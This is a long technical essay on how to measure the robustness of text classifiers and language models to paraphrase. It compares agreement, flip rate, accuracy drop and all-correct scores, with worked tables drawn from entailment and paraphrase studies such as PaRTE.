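# Consistency and accuracy as measures of robustness in language classifiers

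## The tasks, the rewritten test items and the basic scores

A text classifier gives each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Researchers often call a classifier robust when its label stays the same after somebody rewords the text. But suppose a classifier that should judge whether one sentence follows from another returns "entailed" for every input. A test that only counts changed labels would give it a perfect score, even though it ignores the text and is wrong whenever the sentence doesn't follow.

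Rewording the input can change the output of current systems. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers 13 large language models on four datasets of factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling switched off so that it could not cause the differences. Paraphrasing changed whether the answer was right on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases had conflicting answers. These are two of several possible measures of the effect of rewording. The measures are easiest to tell apart in classification, where each answer is one of two or three labels and nobody has to judge whether two long replies mean the same thing.

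### Textual entailment and paraphrase identification

*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) defines textual entailment as a relation between two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if a person with ordinary knowledge of the language and the world can infer from it that the hypothesis is most likely true. The challenge was one round in a series of competitions known as RTE. One of its premises mentions a meeting of the Shanghai Co-operation Organisation (SCO), which binds Russia, China and four former Soviet republics together. The hypothesis is "China is a member of SCO", and the correct label is YES. In another pair, the premise is that an Italian digital rights group has asked the government to investigate Sony, and the hypothesis is "Italy's government investigates Sony". The correct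 label is NO because the government may not have acted on the request.

The definition of entailment is looser than logical consequence. The standard wording, which NIST's guidelines for a later round (*7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011*, 2011) credit to Dagan and colleagues, is based on what a human reader would "typically" infer. Giampiccolo and colleagues told their annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. Some pairs are therefore borderline, and a small change of wording can change their correct label.

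Entailment also has a direction. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks that became a standard benchmark, gives the pair "I have never seen a hummingbird" and "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". The first sentence entails the second, but not vice versa. Two sentences that entail each other are paraphrases.

Paraphrase identification is the task of labelling two sentences as "equivalent" or "not equivalent" in meaning. The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) takes its sentence pairs from online news. One pair is "Zuccarini was ordered held without bail Wednesday by a federal judge in Fort Lauderdale" and "A federal magistrate in Fort Lauderdale ordered him held without bail". A reader would call these equivalent, even though the second leaves out the name and the day. The Quora Question Pairs (QQP) dataset is used for the same task,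 but its pairs are questions that users posted on Quora.

Many entailment datasets have three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" that the premise rules it out, and "neutral" that it could be true or false given the premise. The Sony pair would be "neutral" under this scheme, because the government may or may not have acted on the request. Wang and colleagues keep "entailment" and merge the other two labels into "not_entailment".

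Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not_entailment" affects the scores in two ways. First, it changes which label is the most common. GLUE's hand-written diagnostic set is 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, so merging makes "not_entailment" the largest class, at 58%. Second, it hides some changes of label. If a classifier switches from "neutral" to "contradiction" when somebody rewords the premise, the switch counts as a change only under the three-label scheme. Merging can therefore make a classifier appear more stable, but never less stable.

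### Variants that keep the label and variants that change it

To test a classifier under rewording, an evaluator writes one or more new versions of a test item, called variants. The original and its variants together form a bundle. How to score the classifier's answers depends on whether the rewriting changes the correct label.

A label-preserving variant has the same correct label as the original. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) give a premise saying that the cost of security at a G8 summit near Auchterarder "is expected to top $150 million". Their paraphrase rearranges the clauses and ends with "will top $150 million". The hypothesis, that the organisers will probably spend more than $150 million on security, follows from either version. They also paraphrase the hypothesis, so the bundle has four members, which pair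 either premise with either hypothesis. A classifier that handles the item properly gives all four the same label.

A label-changing variant is a small edit after which a different label is correct. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a benchmark for several kinds of consistency, includes the premise "The man in the blue shirt is relaxing on the rocks". The original hypothesis is that a man is wearing a blue shirt, and the edited one is that a man is not wearing a blue shirt. Adding "not" changes the correct label from entailment to contradiction, so a classifier that gives both versions the same label is wrong on at least one of them.

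Negation does not always have this effect. If the premise gives no information about shoes, then "the man is wearing shoes" and "the man is not wearing shoes" are both neutral, so Jang and colleagues built their negated entailment items only from pairs whose original label was entailment.

People need to do a similar check on paraphrases before anyone copies the old label onto the new item. In an example from Jang and colleagues, the premise was that rockweed, a seaweed, "has been harvested commercially in Nova Scotia", and the hypothesis was that marine vegetation is harvested. An automatic word-substitution method replaced "harvested" with "introduced" and kept the label "entailment", although the hypothesis no longer clearly follows. A classifier then loses a point if it changes its label because of the new meaning, but keeps the point if the changed word has no effect on its answer.

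Even a variant close in meaning to the original may need a different label. Verma and colleagues generated 14,400 paraphrased sentences by machine, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and had crowd workers rate the remaining 2,449 for grammar and meaning. The 1,350 sentences that passed yielded 1,178 pairs of an original item and a variant. The researchers then read the pairs and found 52 (4%) where the old label might not apply, although raters had judged every sentence close in meaning to its source. The steadiest model in their study changed its label on only 90 of the remaining 1,126 pairs, so including the other 52 could have badly distorted that count.

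Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, do not require a paraphrase to keep exactly the same meaning. In some of their items, the task is to judge whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, a man stands in front of a cashier, the hypothesis is that he is smiling, and the new fact is that he got a discount. They accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a variant because it adds a detail but leaves the situation and the label unchanged. They reject a rewrite in which two skateboarders re-wax their boards instead of adjusting the wheels. One author read every paraphrase in context, and on a sample of 100 the four judges reached a kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect). They also tried entailment models as automatic checkers and found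 them too strict. Their criterion seems right for testing classifiers, since the scoring requires the label to stay the same, and a similarity rating is only indirect evidence that it does.

### Accuracy, class balance and the majority baseline

Accuracy is the percentage of items on which the classifier's label matches the correct one, meaning the label that human annotators settled on. In the third RTE challenge, three annotators judged each pair. Any two of them agreed on 87.8% of pairs on average, and the organisers removed the 19.2% of pairs on which annotators disagreed. The remaining pairs are therefore less ambiguous than ordinary text.

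An accuracy figure means little without the class balance, the share of test items with each correct label. Giampiccolo and colleagues aimed for an even split, and 51.25% of the test set is labelled NO. The paraphrase sets are less even. According to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), 68.4% of MRPC items are "equivalent" and 63.2% of QQP items are "not equivalent" in the GLUE development sets, which developers use to tune their systems. The larger class in GLUE's RTE development set makes up 52.7% of items.

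The majority baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common label, so it equals the share of examples with that label. An accuracy of 70% is almost 19 points above the baseline on the third RTE test set but less than 2 points above it on MRPC's development set.

WNLI, one of GLUE's entailment tasks, has two equally common classes in its training set, but 65% of its test set is "not entailment". According to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, systems made no substantial progress on WNLI for some time, and many submissions simply predicted the majority class. *SqueezeBERT* (2020), which presents a faster language model, does so openly and reports 65.1%. The majority-class baseline has to be calculated from the test set, because anyone who used the balanced training set would have expected 50% and might have mistaken 65% for a sign of learning.

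### The four-cell table

Suppose an evaluator has 100 original items, each with one label-preserving variant, and there are two possible labels. The classifier can be right or wrong on the original and right or wrong on the variant, so each pair falls into one of four cells.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| **Original wrong** | 6 | 16 | 22 |
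| **Total** | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The margins show an accuracy of 78% on the originals and 76% on the variants. The all-correct rate, the share of bundles in which the classifier labels every member correctly, is 70% here (the top-left cell).

The agreement rate is the share of bundles in which the classifier gives every member the same label, right or wrong. It includes the 70 pairs in the top-left cell and the 16 in the bottom-right cell, because with only two labels, a classifier that gets both members of a pair wrong must give them the same label. The agreement rate is therefore 86%, and the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the label changes, is 14%.

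Accuracy fell by only two points, although the label changed on 14 pairs. The classifier went from right to wrong on eight pairs and from wrong to right on six (the two off-diagonal cells). The fall in accuracy is the difference between these counts, because gains offset losses, while the flip rate is their sum.

The agreement calculation depends on both conditions in the set-up. With three labels, some of the 16 pairs might contain two different wrong answers, such as "neutral" and "contradiction", so the table would show only that the agreement rate is between 70% and 86%. If the variants changed the correct label, two right answers would be two different labels, so the pairs in the top-left cell would count as disagreements.

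A reader can sometimes rebuild the table from published figures. Verma and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, on entailment data and report an accuracy of 83.83% on the originals and 82.59% on the variants. The model's label changed on 7.99% of the 1,126 pairs. Because there were only two labels, the model got exactly one item right in each of those pairs. It was therefore right on both items in 892 pairs, right then wrong in 52, wrong then right in 38 and wrong on both in 144. The agreement rate is 92.0% and the all-correct rate is 79.2%, and they differ because only the agreement rate counts the 144 pairs that the model got wrong both times.

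### What "consistency" refers to

Researchers use "consistency" for several of these quantities and for some others. Jang and colleagues found "little consensus" on a definition. Three years later, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found that researchers often coin their own definition or give none, and that the definitions sometimes contradict each other. For example, "semantic" consistency requires the same label for two texts with the same meaning, while "negational" consistency requires different labels for two texts with opposite meanings, so an unchanged label is a success on one and a failure on the other.

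The score for stability under rewording also depends on how stability is defined. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines "contrast consistency" as being correct on every member of a set of items that differ by small edits, which typically change the label. This is the all-correct rate, which is 70% for the 100 pairs. Srikanth and colleagues define paraphrastic consistency, or P_C, as the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. For the 100 pairs this is 86%, which matches the agreement rate only because there are two labels. With three labels, a pair with two different wrong answers would still count towards P_C but not towards agreement.

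*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) takes the share of the most common answer instead. For a bundle of *k* paraphrases the score is

(number of members that receive the most common answer) / *k*,

averaged over all bundles. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula under the name "reasoning consistency". If four members of a bundle of five receive one label and the fifth another, the bundle scores 0.8, whereas for the agreement rate it simply fails. This measure is generous to classifiers with two labels, since one label or the other must cover at least half of any bundle. On the 100 pairs, the 86 that agree score 1 and the 14 that do not score 0.5, which makes 93%.

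Other uses of "consistency" have little to do with rewording. "Factual consistency" usually means agreement with known facts or a source document, and "self-consistency" often refers to a method of improving accuracy by sampling several lines of reasoning for one question.

From here on, "consistency" without a qualifier means the agreement rate, which is the share of bundles in which the classifier gives every member the same label, right or wrong.

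## Three meanings of robustness: same prediction, same accuracy, correct every time

Researchers who reword test items usually want to know whether a classifier is robust, but they use the term in at least three senses. They may mean that the classifier gives the same label after rewording, that it is right as often after rewording as before, or that it is right on every version of an item. The same set of answers can be robust in one sense but not in another.

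### Three definitions and one set of answers

Let *f*(*x*) be the label a classifier gives to an item *x*. Let *x′* be a variant of *x* with the same correct label, *y*.

Under the same-prediction meaning, the classifier is robust on the item if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), whether or not the prediction matches the correct label *y*. The score is the agreement rate or, for pairs, the flip rate.

The same-accuracy meaning applies to a whole test set, not to a single item. A classifier is robust in this sense if it labels the same share of originals correctly (*f*(*x*) = *y*) as variants (*f*(*x′*) = *y*). The score is the difference between these shares, which most papers call the accuracy drop.

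Under the correct-every-time reading, the classifier is robust on the item if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*) = *y*. The score is the all-correct rate.

In the earlier example of 100 pairs with two possible labels, the classifier was right both times on 70 pairs, wrong both times on 16, right then wrong on 8, and wrong then right on 6.

| Reading | Score on the 100 pairs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | 86% agreement, 14% flips | 8 + 6 = 14 |
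| Same accuracy | drop of 2 points | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Correct every time | 70% all correct | 8 + 6 + 16 = 30 |

The all-correct rate is the most informative of these scores when it is high. If a classifier is right on both members of 95% of pairs, its agreement rate and accuracy must both be at least 95%. A high agreement rate does not imply a high all-correct rate. An agreement rate of 86% is compatible with an all-correct rate of zero, because every agreement could be a repeated error. An accuracy drop of zero does not even guarantee agreement. If a classifier is right on 50 of 100 originals and only on the variants of the other 50, its accuracy stays at 50% while its flip rate is 100%.

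### Recent studies that use each reading

*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer yes/no questions about medical images, treats robustness as making the same prediction when a question is paraphrased. Its flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The flip rate compares each paraphrase only with the original question. On a subset of 500 questions, the researchers also counted disagreements among all pairs of paraphrases. The two measures had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

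*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) also concerns medical images, and describes accuracy and stability under rephrasing as "distinct axes". On chest X-rays from the PadChest collection, one model reached 78.7% accuracy, but rephrasing flipped 74% of its predictions, a problem that the accuracy figure alone would give little reason to suspect. Further training of a small set of added weights cut the flips to 13%.

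The same-accuracy reading is common in work on general language models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports the mean drop in performance across six multiple-choice benchmarks for each kind of prompt change. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' accuracy and rankings on the original questions with those on sets of paraphrases. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, measures the accuracy gap for two models on the ARC science questions because he suspects that models have memorised benchmark items from their training data.

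An accuracy drop is a sensible measure for that purpose. If memorised questions have inflated a published score, the score should fall when somebody rewords the questions. Only the number of questions the model now gets wrong matters, not which ones. The drop is a poor measure of whether individual answers depend on the wording, and several of these papers use "robustness" to mean both stable accuracy and stable individual answers.

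Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, define robustness as the accuracy drop and also report a flip rate. They gave four small language models 100 items from each of three health datasets. In one condition, they replaced medical terms with everyday words. GPT-4.1-Nano's average accuracy stayed at 66.0%, but its accuracy fell two points on one dataset and rose one point on each of the others.

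In another condition, Zhao and Yang added a false health claim to the prompt, with a note that evidence did not support it. GPT-4.1-Nano and Qwen2.5-7B each changed their label on about 19.5% of items, but GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6. They infer that GPT-4.1-Nano changed more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched from one wrong label to another. That may be right, but Qwen2.5-7B could also have lost just as many correct answers and corrected six more wrong ones, which would account for the 2-point difference on 300 items. Deciding between these explanations would require separate counts of the items that went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong label to another.

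*Same Question, Different Answers* uses the correct-every-time meaning in its "reliable capability" score, which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. The "reliability gap" is the difference between that share and the share answered correctly in at least one wording. For the 100 pairs, the two shares are 70% and 84%, so the gap is 14 points. This equals the flip rate because each original has only one variant and there are only two labels.

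*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) applies the same idea to changes of format. The researchers write each question as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended, with three paraphrases in each format. They reject accuracy per format as a measure of robustness because two models with similar accuracies may succeed on entirely different questions. Their main score is the share of questions that a model solves in all four formats. This is much more lenient than requiring a correct answer every time, because a model solves a format if it gets two of the three paraphrases right. A question can therefore count as solved with four wrong answers out of twelve.

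The number of variants also affects the scores. Adding a variant can turn an all-correct bundle into a failure but never the reverse. Similarly, a flip rate that counts any change among several paraphrases can rise but not fall as the evaluator adds more. An all-correct rate of 70% with one variant per item is therefore a weaker result than 70% with ten.

### Failures after a correct first answer

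Many studies discard the items that the classifier got wrong in their original wording and count failures only among the rest. This conditional failure rate is

(number of items right on the original and wrong on the variant) / (number of items right on the original).

For the 100 pairs, the conditional failure rate is 8/78, or 10.3%. Among the 78 pairs whose original was classified correctly, every change of label is an error, however many labels the task has, so switches between wrong labels don't affect the rate. For pairs, the all-correct rate equals the accuracy on the originals multiplied by one minus the conditional failure rate. Here that is 0.78 × 70/78 = 0.70.

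Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, use this form for textual entailment. They generated five paraphrases of each hypothesis and counted an item as a failure if any of them changed the model's label. They kept only items whose original version the model got right, so that differences in overall performance would not distort the result. On MNLI, a large entailment dataset with three labels, RoBERTa-large was right on 90.56% of the originals, and at least one paraphrase changed the label on 11.56% of those.

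Restricting the test to items the model first got right works less well when accuracy is low. On the second part of ANLI, a harder entailment dataset, RoBERTa-large was right on only 27% of the 1,000 originals, which is worse than random guessing among three equally common labels. 730 items were therefore excluded, and some of the remaining 270 were probably lucky guesses, as Arakelyan and colleagues suggest. The failure rate rose to 42.80%, but a lucky guess that disappears after rewording is weak evidence that the model once understood the item. Accuracy therefore still affects the failure rate after the initial errors are removed.

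The conditional form is also standard in adversarial testing, where an attack program searches for small edits that make a classifier fail. Researchers call the result the attack success rate. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, point out that the usual formula assumes the edits keep the correct label. They had GPT-4 judge the edited MNLI items, with an estimated error of 10–20%, and found that three of the five attack programs changed the correct label on about 40% of items on average. When they counted only the edits that kept the correct label and escaped a detector, the success rate of TextFooler, one of the attacks, against the language model GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. Part of this fall is due to the detector, which they had trained on TextFooler's edits.

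A comparison between models can come out differently once the discarded items return. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a program to write paraphrases that keep the meaning of a factual question but make a model answer it wrongly. They report the size of the subset behind each failure rate, which makes it possible to check. On a dataset called SimpleQuestions, with the smaller version of their program, the results for two models were:

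| | DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original question | 34.4% | 25.1% |
| Failures among those, one paraphrase | 32.9% | 23.7% |
| Right at first with no failure afterwards, as a share of all questions | 23.1% | 19.2% |

The last row follows from the other two. LLaMA-3.1-8B has the lower failure rate, but DeepSeek-V3 answered more questions correctly without a later failure. DeepSeek-V3's failure rate covers about 900 more questions, which may well be harder. In the same data, the failure rate rises with the number of paraphrases. For GPT-5, one paraphrase caused an error on 9.8% of the questions that it had first answered correctly, and at least one of five paraphrases caused an error on 25.3%.

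In the example of 100 pairs, the conditional failure rate excludes the 22 items that the classifier first got wrong. The classifier repeated the error on 16 of them and corrected it on 6, but the rate would still be 10.3% if it had repeated all 22 errors or corrected all 22. The rate also depends on which wording the dataset's author happened to choose as the original. If the variants had been the originals, 6 of 76 correct answers would have become wrong, a rate of 7.9%.

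*Same Question, Different Answers* accounts for the missing items by reporting both conditional rates, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For the 100 pairs, these are 10.3% and 27.3% (6/22). *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* instead divides the number of items the model gets right in every format by the number it gets right in at least one. Applied to the two wordings in the 100 pairs, this gives 70/84, or 83%, regardless of which wording came first, but it still leaves out the items the model gets wrong both times.

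### The PaRTE study

Verma and colleagues explicitly argue for the same-prediction meaning of robustness. Their test set, PaRTE, dates from 2023, and the models they tested are now old. But their argument applies to any classifier, and they publish enough numbers to reconstruct every cell of the table, which few newer papers do.

The 1,126 pairs in PaRTE come from the 2,400 test pairs of the first three RTE challenges. A paraphrasing model based on T5, a language model that turns one text into another, generated three versions of every premise and every hypothesis. To limit shared words, a paraphrase could have a Jaccard index of at most 0.75 with its original. This index is the number of distinct words that two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Crowd workers rated how close each paraphrase was in meaning to its original on a scale from 0 to 100, and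 only paraphrases that scored above 75 were kept. Of the final pairs, 402 have only a paraphrased premise, 602 have only a paraphrased hypothesis, and 122 have both.

The five classifiers ranged from simple to fairly advanced for the time. The bag-of-words model (BoW) averages numerical representations of the words and ignores their order. The BiLSTM processes the words in sequence in both directions. BERT and RoBERTa are language models that learned from large amounts of unlabelled text before being trained on entailment. Verma and colleagues trained these four on MNLI and merged its "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "not entailed" for the test. They did not train GPT-3 on the task but asked it whether the premise entailed the hypothesis.

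The first three columns of figures below come from the study. The last two follow from them, since there are only two labels.

| Model | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, variants | Flip rate | Right then wrong / wrong then right | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoW | 53.99% | 54.70% | 15.27% | 82 / 90 | 46.7% |
| BiLSTM | 51.59% | 51.24% | 16.69% | 96 / 92 | 43.1% |
| BERT | 72.11% | 72.55% | 9.50% | 51 / 56 | 67.6% |
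| RoBERTa | 83.83% | 82.59% | 7.99% | 52 / 38 | 79.2% |
| GPT-3 | 80.90% | 79.12% | 10.12% | 67 / 47 | 75.0% |

Paraphrasing both sentences caused more flips than paraphrasing one, with increases ranging from 3.55 percentage points for GPT-3 to 6.01 for the BiLSTM. Verma and colleagues found no meaningful difference between items whose correct label was "entailed" and the others.

Verma and colleagues found that RoBERTa changed its label on 5.5% of the pairs where its first answer was right and on 20.88% of the pairs where it was wrong. The model may have been less confident in its wrong answers. They suggest looking at confidence but leave this to later work. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* provides some support for the idea, because the medical model changed its answer more often on questions where its probabilities were spread more evenly over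 the possible answers.

However, much of the gap between 5.5% and 20.88% follows from arithmetic. If accuracy is the same before and after rewording, as many answers must go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. When a classifier is usually right, that number is a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. RoBERTa started with 944 right answers and 182 wrong ones. The 52 right answers that became wrong are 5.5% of 944, and the 38 wrong answers that became right are 20.9% of 182. For the BiLSTM, which was right about half the time, the two rates are 16.5% and 16.9%. RoBERTa's wrong answers were less stable than its right ones, but the same would be true of nearly any classifier with high and steady accuracy.

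### Gains and losses that cancel out

Verma and colleagues use the flip rate instead of the change in accuracy partly because flips in opposite directions cancel out when accuracy is calculated. In their results, the BiLSTM had the highest flip rate of the five models but the smallest change in accuracy. It lost 96 correct answers and gained 92, so its accuracy fell by only 0.35 points. A researcher who relied on the change in accuracy would call it the most robust model in the study.

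Newer models behave in a similar way. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested GPT-3.5 on 511 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers graded every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and took the most common grade across all wordings of each question. Accuracy based on these grades was only 0.5 points higher than on the original wordings, but the most common grade differed from the original wording's grade on 16.5% of questions. Some of those differences are between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which would not affect accuracy. Even so, the half-point change in accuracy is a very poor measure of how often the answers depended on the wording.

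This reason is a sound argument against using the change in accuracy, but not for preferring the flip rate to the all-correct rate. Losses and gains don't cancel out in the all-correct rate either, because a pair with one wrong answer counts as a failure whichever answer is wrong. The choice between these two measures depends on the other reason.

### Whether a robust classifier should keep its wrong answers

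The other reason is that a robust model should not change its prediction when an example is paraphrased, "even if the prediction on the original unmodified example was ...". A model that misclassifies the original is therefore penalized for classifying the paraphrase correctly and credited for repeating the error.

RoBERTa corrected 38 errors and repeated 144. If it had repeated the 38 as well, its flip rate would have fallen from 7.99% to 4.62%, and it would have counted as considerably more robust. But its accuracy on the variants would also have fallen, from 82.59% to 79.22%. A developer who selected models by flip rate alone would therefore prefer the less accurate version.

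The results for BERT and GPT-3 show the effect in real data. Verma and colleagues note that GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but changed its predictions more often, and they take this as a sign that better performance may not bring robustness. BERT gave the same label to both members of 1,019 pairs and GPT-3 to both members of 1,012, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-3 was right on both members of 844 pairs and BERT on only 761, so GPT-3's all-correct rate was more than seven percentage points higher. BERT led on agreement because it repeated a wrong answer on 258 pairs, compared with 168 for GPT-3.

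Half of this position, treating a corrected error as a fault, has a good defence. A paraphrase contains no new information that could justify a better answer, so if the classifier is wrong on one wording and right on another, its answer depended on something that should not matter. Which wording is the "original" is an accident of how somebody built the dataset, and swapping them would turn the corrected error into a new error. The 38 corrections are therefore evidence of sensitivity to wording, just as the 52 losses are.

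When a classifier makes the same error on a text and its paraphrase, we learn only that this rewording did not change the label. The classifier may have represented the meaning of both versions correctly and drawn the same bad inference, relied on one misleading word that survived the rewording, or ignored the text altogether. It is reasonable not to count such a pair as a paraphrase failure, but that doesn't justify counting it as a success in a score that people use to rank models.

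Verma and colleagues say in their introduction that robustness to paraphrase is necessary for a system that understands language, though it may not be a sufficient test of full understanding. On this view, it is no objection that a classifier can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test was never meant to certify correctness. This is a fair answer to the charge that the flip rate is meaningless, since a classifier that labels "The man left" and "The man departed" differently, given the same premise, has certainly got at least one of them wrong.

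But meeting a necessary condition isn't enough to show that a classifier is good. A flip rate of 16% shows that something is wrong, but a flip rate of 2% shows only that one possible problem is rare. So the reply doesn't justify calling one model better than another because it flipped less, unless "better" only means less sensitive to wording.

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) study classifiers whose inputs, mostly images, undergo small changes. An appendix distinguishes three views of robustness. The first requires the classifier to be right on every input near the original. The second requires it to be right on the original and to give every nearby input the same label. The third requires only that nearby inputs get the same label, so that "true labels are never a factor". Zhang and Sun reject this same-prediction view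 for their own work because a classifier that always predicts one class satisfies it completely, even when its accuracy is no better than guessing.

For label-preserving variants, the two views that Zhang and Sun accept are equivalent, and both lead to the all-correct rate. If the classifier is right on the original and the correct label has not changed, giving the variant the same label is also right. The views differ only when a nearby input has a different correct label, and Zhang and Sun warn against inferring that a prediction is correct merely because it matches a correct prediction nearby. Verma and colleagues guard against the same mistake by manually checking their paraphrases.

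Zhang and Sun also argue that a classifier would be useless if it were consistent everywhere. If all inputs within a certain distance of each other had to get the same label, almost all images would have to share one label, because a long enough series of small steps connects almost any two images. This argument does not apply directly to paraphrases, because a series of true paraphrases keeps the original meaning. A classifier can therefore be consistent on all of them and still separate different meanings. The argument matters for text mainly when the paraphrases are loose, since a series of rewrites that are each "close enough" can end at a sentence with a different correct label.

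Part of this disagreement is about what to call the agreement rate. An older practice avoids the problem by measuring consistency and correctness separately. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, asked models to complete factual statements in several wordings, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". They state that consistency does not require correct answers, and they treat correctness as a separate objective. Averaged over the types of fact they tested, BERT-large was right on 48.1% of the facts in their standard wording, gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of wordings, and was right in every wording on 29.5% of the facts.

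Elazar and colleagues report both figures, which seems better than dropping the agreement rate or calling it robustness. A developer who wants to know how much wording affects a model can look at the agreement rate, 61.1%. Someone who has to rely on the model's answers without knowing how the next user will phrase a question needs the rate at which the model is correct every time, 29.5%.

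## How accuracy limits consistency

Not every combination of agreement and accuracy is possible. Suppose there are two labels and a classifier is right on 99% of the originals and 99% of the variants. It can change its label on at most 2% of the pairs, because every changed pair contains a wrong answer and the classifier is wrong on only 1% of the originals and 1% of the variants. A classifier that is right on half of the originals and half of the variants could change its label on every pair or on none.

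This matters when comparing classifiers of different accuracy. Verma and colleagues trained four models on entailment and observed that the more accurate ones changed their labels less often. Part of that trend follows from arithmetic and would appear even if all four models were equally sensitive to paraphrase.

### The lowest and highest possible agreement

Let *a* be the accuracy on the originals, *b* the accuracy on the variants, and *r* the share of pairs on which the classifier is right both times. It is then right on the original alone in a share *a* − *r* of the pairs, right on the variant alone in *b* − *r*, and wrong on both in the remaining 1 − *a* − *b* + *r*. If there are only two labels and the variants keep the correct label, two wrong answers must match, so

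agreement = *r* + (1 − *a* − *b* + *r*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*r*.

For given accuracies, agreement depends only on *r*. The classifier can't be right on both members of a pair more often than it is right on either one, so *r* is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Substituting that value gives an agreement of 1 − |*a* − *b*|. At the other end, *r* can't be negative, and neither can the share of pairs with two errors. This means that *r* is at least zero or *a* + *b* − 1, whichever is larger, and the agreement is then |*a* + *b* − 1|. The full range is

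|*a* + *b* − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the same bounds for two observers, such as a person and an image classifier, classifying the same pictures. The mathematics is the same when one classifier classifies two wordings of each item. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, with accuracies of 78% and 76%, agreement could range from 54% to 98%, and it was 86%.

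The upper bound means that the flip rate is at least as large as the accuracy drop. If rewording lowers a classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points, the classifier must have changed its label on at least 20% of the pairs. The flip rate can also be much larger than the drop. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing questions about pathology slides had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models, yet it changed 8–23% of their answers.

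The lower bound is useful to a tester who doesn't know the correct labels. Every flip contains exactly one error, so the average of the two error rates is at least half the flip rate. The BiLSTM in Verma and colleagues' study changed its label on 16.69% of pairs, so its average error rate had to be at least 8.3%. Its actual error rate was 48.6%, which shows that the bound can be very weak. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for models that predict the columns of a table. The size of such a model's self-contradictions sets a minimum for its error.

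### Agreement when the errors are unrelated

Most classifiers will fall somewhere between the extremes, so it helps to have a reference point inside the range. A natural choice is the agreement we would see if being right on the original had no bearing on being right on the variant. The share of pairs with two right answers is then *ab*, and the expected agreement is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

| Accuracy on originals and variants | Lowest agreement | Agreement under independence | Highest agreement |
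|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 1 |

A classifier with 90% accuracy makes 10 errors on 100 original inputs and 10 on their variants. If no pair contains two errors, the prediction flips in 20 pairs and agreement is 80%. If the errors are independent, we expect one pair with two errors, 81 with two right answers and 18 flips, for an expected agreement of 82%. If the errors all fall on the same 10 pairs, no predictions flip. A classifier with 50% accuracy reaches 82% agreement only if its errors on the two wordings are strongly correlated.

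*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares image models with people, concludes from the same formula that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy". That is a fair description when accuracy is near 100%, because agreement must then be high wherever the errors fall, but less so at 70% accuracy, where agreement can range from 40% to 100%.

Independence is a useful reference point but an unrealistic assumption about a classifier. An item that depends on an obscure fact is usually still hard when reworded, so errors should recur on the same items and agreement should exceed the independence value. Exceeding that value is therefore unremarkable, which becomes important for larger bundles.

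### What changes with three labels

With three labels, a classifier can get both inputs in a pair wrong and give them different labels. The upper bound does not change, because the classifier could still give the same label whenever it gets both inputs wrong. The lower bound becomes the larger of *a* + *b* − 1 and zero.

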